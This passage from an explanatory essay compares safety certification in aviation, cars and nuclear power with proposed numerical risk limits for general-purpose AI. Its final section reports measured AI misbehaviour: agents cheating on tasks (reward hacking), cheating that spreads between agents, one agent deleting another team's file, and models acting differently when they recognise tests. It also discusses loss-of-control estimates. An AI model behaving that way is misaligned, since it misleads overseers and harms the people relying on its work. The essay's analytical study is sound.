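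The restriction works only if engineers classify the failure condition correctly. Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS as major, so a learned system doing the same job could have qualified for Level C.

### Where the rules stand

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects through special conditions. EASA is still developing the formal rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated November 10, 2025, and sets general requirements for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these requirements to particular parts of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses or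 the second proposal.

The proposal also sorts systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can act under the supervision of a person who can override them. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would at first limit how critical AI systems could be, and would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems whose processing nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, this standard would exclude most neural networks, whatever their test results.

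In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and Level 3 systems, which work with little or no human supervision. According to the anonymous summary, the draft would let a system that clearly makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, except where the most catastrophic failures are possible. This would depart from traditional certification, which gives no credit for the accidents that a system prevents.

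Industry is writing a more detailed standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and only up to Level C. For air traffic control software, it would go one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

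The FAA has started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours low-risk uses first, existing rules wherever they work, and "learned" systems over "learning" ones, which keep changing in service. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early case from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Collins wanted to use a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is Level D, and Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance.

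Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA has doubts about the draft standard because it focuses on how developers build a network rather than on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the trained network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This is reasonable, because nobody has yet shown how much a good training process reduces the failure rate. But measurements can't replace a good process, because they depend on well-chosen and correctly labeled test data. There is no agreement on guidance for Levels A and B.

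### What a proof about a network says

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once. An engineer states a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays in that range", and a program tries to prove it or find an input that violates it. If the problem is too hard, the program runs out of time without doing either.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for most certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks, totaling about 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds, and scores five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

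In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One was that the network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

The difficulty comes from the function inside each artificial neuron, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If the set of neurons passing numbers on is fixed, the rest is ordinary linear algebra. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, or about a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

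Verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating the range of values each neuron can receive. Suppose a neuron receives 2x − y + 1. If x is between 0.5 and 1 and y is between 0 and 1, the result is between 1 and 3, so the neuron always passes it on and the verifier has only one case to check. If x can be as low as 0 and y as high as 2, the result can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the verifier may have to check positive and negative values separately.

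Reluplex needed days of computing to check one property across the 45 networks. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, later turned the ACAS Xu properties into 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes each, and the leading programs solve all of them. In about a quarter of the problems, the programs find a counterexample, which shows that a network lacks a property it was meant to have.

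Since 2022 the competition has also included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, so size is no longer an absolute barrier. But the properties to be proved are modest. A typical one is that slightly changing the brightness of some pixels in one photograph does not change the answer. For the runway detector, an engineer might prove that changing pixel brightness by up to 1 percent in a given photograph never moves a detected corner by more than two pixels. The proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they are all nearly identical. It would not cover the same runway in fog, and nobody can write a formula that picks out every possible picture of a runway.

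ACAS Xu is easier to verify because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can describe a whole class of encounters in a few inequalities. But a proof about its advice does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns, what the other pilot does and whether the sensors are right. The proof also normally assumes exact arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. A verifier checks only the properties it is given, so the proof does not cover hazards missing from the engineers' list.

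Proofs can still reduce the amount of testing needed. If they rule out errors in 99 percent of flying time, the error rate in the remaining 1 percent can be as high as 1 in 10 million per hour and the overall rate will still be 1 in a billion. Showing that the system meets the higher rate takes a hundredth as much testing, provided the engineers know how much flying time the proofs cover.

### A simple monitor in charge

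The opposite approach is to assume that the network will make mistakes and add a monitor. The monitor is conventional software, simple enough to certify in the usual way, that takes over if the network is about to take the aircraft outside safe limits. It can do this without being able to find a runway itself. For example, it might only compare the network's estimate of the aircraft's position with the one from the instrument landing system, and break off the landing if they differ by too much.

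Suppose the learned part makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor misses one such error in a million, the rate of undetected errors is

(1 in 1,000) × (1 in 1 million) = 1 in 1 billion per hour

This gives an airliner's reliability from a mediocre network only if the second figure is the chance that the monitor misses an error *given that the network has made one*. Low sun that causes the network to make an error may also cause a monitor that uses the same camera to miss it. If that happens in 1 percent of the network's errors, the rate of undetected errors is 1 in 100,000 per hour, 10,000 times the target.

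Engineers also cannot establish the figure by waiting for real errors. By the 3/n rule, the monitor would have to catch 3 million errors without a miss. At one error per 1,000 hours, that would take 3 billion hours, the same number that ruled out testing the network alone. Engineers can inject artificial errors much faster, but these may not resemble the real ones. The case for the monitor therefore has to rest mainly on its being simple enough to verify completely, as Littlewood and Rushby argued for pairing a complex program with a simple one.

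The monitor's computer can also fail. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and an automatic test checks it before each one-hour flight, it is unavailable for an average of 5 flights in a million. That alone is five times the allowed amount, so the design needs a second monitor computer or a warning to the crew when the first fails.

Finally, detecting an error helps only if the backup can handle it. Monitors that rarely miss an error tend to raise false alarms. If a monitor switches to the backup once every 100 hours, mostly because of false alarms, the switch can go dangerously wrong at most once in 10 million times, and even that would use up the whole allowance of one dangerous failure per billion hours. Breaking off a landing is a good backup because it is well practised and there is plenty of fuel in reserve. A learned system that controls an aircraft in a dive may have no equally safe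 backup.

A variant for ACAS Xu avoids some of these problems because engineers already have a table of correct answers, which the network only compresses. Werner and colleagues describe a hybrid called Safety Net, which uses less memory than the table while keeping the advice correct. In one version, engineers prove in advance where the network agrees with the table, and the aircraft keeps the original parts of the table for everywhere else. This is about as strong as evidence for a neural network gets, but it depends on having such a table, and none exists for recognising runways.

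Designers of conventional systems can sometimes use independent backups to justify a lower assurance level for a part. EASA's 2024 paper does not allow this for anything inside the package that contains the learned model, but EASA says it will revisit the restriction when it has more experience.

### Evidence from the road

Driverless cars are the one case where a learned system's record in service is beginning to approach a target for deaths. People driving on American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, and in recent years the figure has been nearer 1.2. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes

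3 ÷ (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million miles

without a death, or 300 million miles at a rate of exactly one per 100 million. A fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 250 million miles in one year.

At an average of 30 miles per hour, one death per 100 million miles is one per 3.3 million hours. That is about 300 times the rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition on an airliner, and three times the rate allowed for all of them together. The car figure counts deaths, while the airliner limits count failures, each of which can kill hundreds of people. Large jets worldwide fly about 78 million hours a year, so even if all of them carried the same learned system, they would need 38 years without a failure to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

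The strongest published results come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 percent, but excluded zero. Waymo's cars also had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

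These results are weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers would average only about 0.7 deaths over that distance and would have a 50 percent chance of having none. Deciding which deaths to count is also hard. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If researchers count one death against the driverless fleet, the distance needed to support a claim that its death rate is no higher than the human rate rises from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8 billion miles.

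Serious injuries are a sensible substitute for deaths while deaths are so few, much as the NRC uses core damage in place of deaths from radiation. The substitution fails if driverless cars avoid common crashes but have a rare kind that is unusually deadly. The 3/n rule also assumes that the software stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating it and moving into new cities. The record is therefore evidence about a series of related systems, and about Waymo's ability to change them without making them worse.

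Collecting evidence on the road also exposes the public to the risk being measured. That is easier to justify when the alternative is human drivers, who kill around 40,000 Americans a year. In an airliner, the alternative to a learned flight control system is a conventional one that almost never fails.

### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024 the American NRC, the British Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It sets no failure rate for AI. The three regulators want scrutiny to depend on how much harm a failure could do and how much autonomy the system has. They think existing safety engineering principles still apply, and advise designers to make the rest of the plant stay safe if the AI fails.

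Existing policies on digital equipment already take a similar approach. The NRC makes applicants assume that a shared software fault has disabled the digital protection system, and it would be hard to exempt a learned system from that assumption. British inspectors look for evidence that the makers of safety software followed excellent practice, and for separate evidence from independent checks that gives confidence in the finished product. For a neural network, the evidence of excellent practice is weak because the industry has no settled standard for it. Independent checks are more promising, because testers can run a reactor protection system through thousands of simulated demands, if anyone can show that the simulations are realistic.

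Nuclear plant owners have begun with uses that do not involve controlling the reactor. In 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon in California announced a generative AI tool for searching the plant's documents. Such a tool does not need to be counted as a safety measure in the plant's risk assessment, so its failure does not change the calculated core damage frequency.

A wrong answer can, however, make core damage more likely if operators rely on it in an emergency. In the invented power-cut example, operators with a working steam-driven pump fail to restore electricity in time in 10 percent of cases. If bad advice raised that to 20 percent, the core damage frequency from power cuts would go from 12 to about 21.5 per million reactor-years, even though every pump and generator was as reliable as before.

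## Numerical risk targets for general-purpose AI

No regulator has set a maximum probability of catastrophe for general-purpose AI models. Researchers have described what such a limit could look like, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a number. Developers and lawmakers instead rely mostly on tests of what a model can do.

### Proposed limits

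A risk threshold pairs a harm with its highest acceptable probability. For example, a regulator might rule that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cybercrime by more than 1 percentage point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose rules of this form but don't specify the numbers, because they think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose them.

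Before choosing a number, a regulator has to decide which harms count, over what period, and against what baseline. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. The choice of baseline then matters a great deal. If ten developers each add 1 percentage point to a risk, and each compares its model with a world that already contains the others, all ten can meet a 1-point limit while the total risk rises by about 10 points.

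The number also depends on how broad the category is, as when British officials divided their allowance among a hundred failure conditions. American rocket launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced them with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is about the sum of the old limits.

Industries disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so copying a figure from one of them is not enough to set a target for general-purpose AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

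In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

Russell's starting point is far stricter than the US NRC's benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. His conclusion also implies a present extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, equivalent to a 10 percent risk spread over a century. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has put the probability of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 percent, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, at 25 percent. If a 10 percent risk were spread over the next decade instead of a century, Russell's ratio would be ten times larger.

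The NRC's health objectives lead to a looser limit than Russell's. They allow a reactor to add 5 in 10 million a year to a neighbour's risk of prompt death. Extinction kills everyone, so a yearly extinction risk of 5 in 10 million would add that much to each person's risk. Russell's limit is 50 to 500 times stricter. Some extra strictness makes sense, because the NRC's objective does not account for how many people die at once and nobody could learn from an extinction, but no calculation determines how much. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, which would resemble aviation's severity classes.

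Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants developers to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he and three students called this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb. Compton said in 1959 that he had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

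PC Gamer reports that Tegmark puts the Compton constant, the probability of losing control of an advanced AI once somebody has built it, at 90 percent. Because the constant assumes that the AI has been built, it is not a yearly risk. If the chance of anyone building one next year were 1 percent, a Compton constant of 90 percent would mean a 0.9 percent chance of losing control to an AI built that year. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculated the constant by an agreed method, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

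### What developers and laws use now

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies based on such thresholds.

A model's capabilities are an imperfect measure of its risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well others can stop them. Koessler and colleagues still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They would use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

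Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Ten groups attempt one each year, and without AI each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Doubling each group's chance would use up the allowance, so the capability threshold should be set at the point where the model can do that. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, it could raise the remaining group's chance to eleven times its original level before reaching the limit. A real calculation would need the number of groups and their chances of success, which nobody knows.

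The laws set no maximum probability of harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by severity, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents.

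The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. This threshold identifies which models need scrutiny. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show compliance, goes somewhat further. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities and justify accepting whatever risk remains. They may add probability estimates to the tiers, and they choose the acceptable level of risk themselves.

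### A ransomware model, step by step

Since 2025, several groups have tried to produce the risk estimates that a threshold would need. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes ways to sample possible hazards, trace chains of cause and effect, and record the assessors' reasoning in a workbook. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a similar approach to estimate yearly losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each estimate has four factors:

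expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched weakness in internet-facing software. The group copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands payment.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses without AI. To count the attackers, they assumed that the three largest ransomware operations had 150 affiliated groups each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700. They assumed that about 200 of these were of the right kind, then narrowed the count further to a most likely figure of 10, with a range from 1 to 40. The first input to their estimate therefore had a 40-fold range before they considered AI.

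The chance of success works like a path through an event tree, because the attackers have to succeed at every step. The model gives them a 70 percent chance of gaining higher access rights, a 65 percent chance of spreading through the network, an 80 percent chance of encrypting the files and about a 30 percent chance of being paid. The chance of completing all four is

0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.30 ≈ 11 percent

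The full model includes further steps, such as breaking in. Its percentages are based on scattered reports and expert review, because criminals rarely publish their failures and many victims hide attacks. Reactor analysts, by contrast, can take many of their branch probabilities from the service records of pumps and generators.

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, ranked by difficulty. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to imagine an AI that could solve every task up to a given level, and to estimate how each factor would change. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. With ten factors and five difficulty levels, each expert had 50 estimates to make per round. *A Methodology for Quantitative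 AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the nuclear industry also relies on this kind of expert elicitation.

A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Some results were so high that the mean exceeded at least three quarters of all the results. Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five imaginary experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones.

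The human experts were not always consistent either. For one factor, an expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

Murray and colleagues used the simulated experts for nine scenarios. Current AI raised the estimated expected loss in seven of them and lowered it in two. The decreases came partly from the method. For example, a quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or 19 has a mean of 10. If a simulated expert replaces that estimate with a range of 5 to 7, the mean falls to 6, even if the expert has no reason to think that AI hinders attackers.

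Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their model is more useful for locating disagreement, because it helps experts who differ about the total see that they mostly differ about how many attackers AI would attract and how much damage each attack would do. The model also needs frequent updates because the technology and criminals' tactics change. The best Cybench score in the 2025 model was 55 percent, but Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic later called the benchmark saturated, with pass rates near 100 percent.

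Ransomware is one of the easier risks to estimate, because criminals have carried out thousands of attacks and the losses can be measured in dollars. There is no such record for estimating the risk of losing control over an AI.

### Measured rates of misbehaviour

Testers can measure how often AI agents misbehave in a particular set of tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. For "reward hacking", which means cheating to complete a task, the tracker lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

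Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

These rates look easy to compare with the targets, but they count different things.

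| Figure | What it counts | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | One catastrophic failure condition of an airliner | Flight hour |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | Human extinction (Russell's limit) | Year |
| 90 percent | Loss of control (Tegmark's estimate) | Superintelligent AI built |
| 0.8 percent | Cheating by the best model | Test run |

An average over scenarios can hide large differences between them. An agent that cheated in one in five runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would have an average cheating rate of 0.8 percent. A company whose daily work resembled that scenario would see cheating in 20 percent of tasks.

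The measured rate of cheating also depends on the denominator. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, and 37.1 percent of those passes, or about 15 percent of all runs, involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3 percent of Cybench logs. Telling models not to cheat reduced their tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more. Without cheating, the pass rate would have been 26.1 percent instead of 41.5 percent, so cheating also affects risk models that use benchmark scores.

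An agent's failure rate can change with what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no earlier work to look at, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly understate the rate in a team, much as a pump's own failure rate understates the risk that a shared cause disables every pump.

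To get from cheating in tests to catastrophe in use, an analyst would need at least three numbers:

catastrophes per hour = tempting situations per hour × chance of cheating in one × chance that the cheating causes a catastrophe

Tests like Gray Swan's measure only the second, and only for situations that the testers chose. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent meets a tempting situation once in 100 hours, cheats in 0.8 percent of those situations, and causes a catastrophe in one in a million cases of cheating. The result is 8 catastrophes in 100 billion hours, well below the aircraft limit. If one in 1,000 cases of cheating causes a catastrophe instead, the result is 80 times the limit. Nobody has measured how often cheating leads to catastrophe, and the calculation excludes catastrophes that do not involve cheating.

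Even a probability of catastrophe below the aircraft limit might not be acceptable for AI, because AI systems could run for many more hours than aircraft fly. The world's large jets flew about 78 million hours in 2025, while a million copies of an AI agent running continuously would work 8.8 billion hours a year. If each copy had an 8 in 100 billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, the million copies would cause one about every 17 months on average. A limit for AI would have to apply to all copies together, or become stricter as their number grew.

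Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported from actual use, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. These reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody has verified them and nobody knows how many hours of use they came from.

### Should regulators adopt a number now?

Anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some risk on behalf of other people, whether or not they say so. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold would make that choice explicit. A developer that sets its limit before estimating the risk also finds it harder to decide afterwards that the estimate is acceptable. Measuring different dangers in the same unit, such as deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons, makes a developer less likely to tolerate a large risk in one area while spending heavily on a small risk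 in another. A threshold also lets developers choose the cheapest safeguards that work, while making them responsible for showing that the safeguards are enough.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably check the estimates. When competent experts differ by a factor of ten, a developer can pick assumptions that put its model just under the limit, and the calculation makes that choice look scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors, and that a different assessor estimate each step of a scenario so that no one person can control the overall estimate. These measures would make manipulation harder, but they would not supply the missing data.

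The problem is worse for extinction. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience that the risk is below 1 in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without an extinction. A developer could therefore rely only on an argument, and the chance of a mistake in that argument would almost certainly exceed the limit. If developers must prove compliance, Russell's limit would in effect ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction. Russell may accept this, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. But such a ban would undercut the argument that a threshold makes society's choice explicit, because the public would be debating a probability when the real decision was whether to allow the technology.

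Koessler and colleagues reply that a threshold can inform a decision without determining it. Exceeding the threshold might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. The NRC similarly uses its safety goals as guides.

This reply is convincing for harms such as ransomware. A rough estimate is enough whenever it differs from the threshold by more than its likely error. Suppose a regulator set the threshold for added losses at $100 million a year. An estimate between $30 million and $300 million would not show whether a model complied, but it would be a good reason to look more closely. If the estimate were $5 billion, losses would exceed the threshold even if the estimate were ten times too high.

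The reply works only if crossing the threshold has consequences that the developer cannot waive. A company that only has to "consider" its own estimate can write down any number and release the model anyway. The NRC's goals have influence partly because the agency reviews plant owners' calculations and has separate, binding rules to enforce. General-purpose AI has few comparable rules, so an advisory threshold would have less influence.

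Regulators could still use a numerical risk threshold for loss of control to trigger an inquiry. If the trigger were 1 in 10,000 and an executive publicly put the risk at 10 percent, that estimate would be a thousand times the trigger, and the company would have to explain either why the executive was wrong or why it was continuing. The explanation could not show that the true risk was below 1 in 10,000. Regulators could reasonably adopt such triggers now, provided they keep capability thresholds and required safeguards in place even when risk estimates are low.
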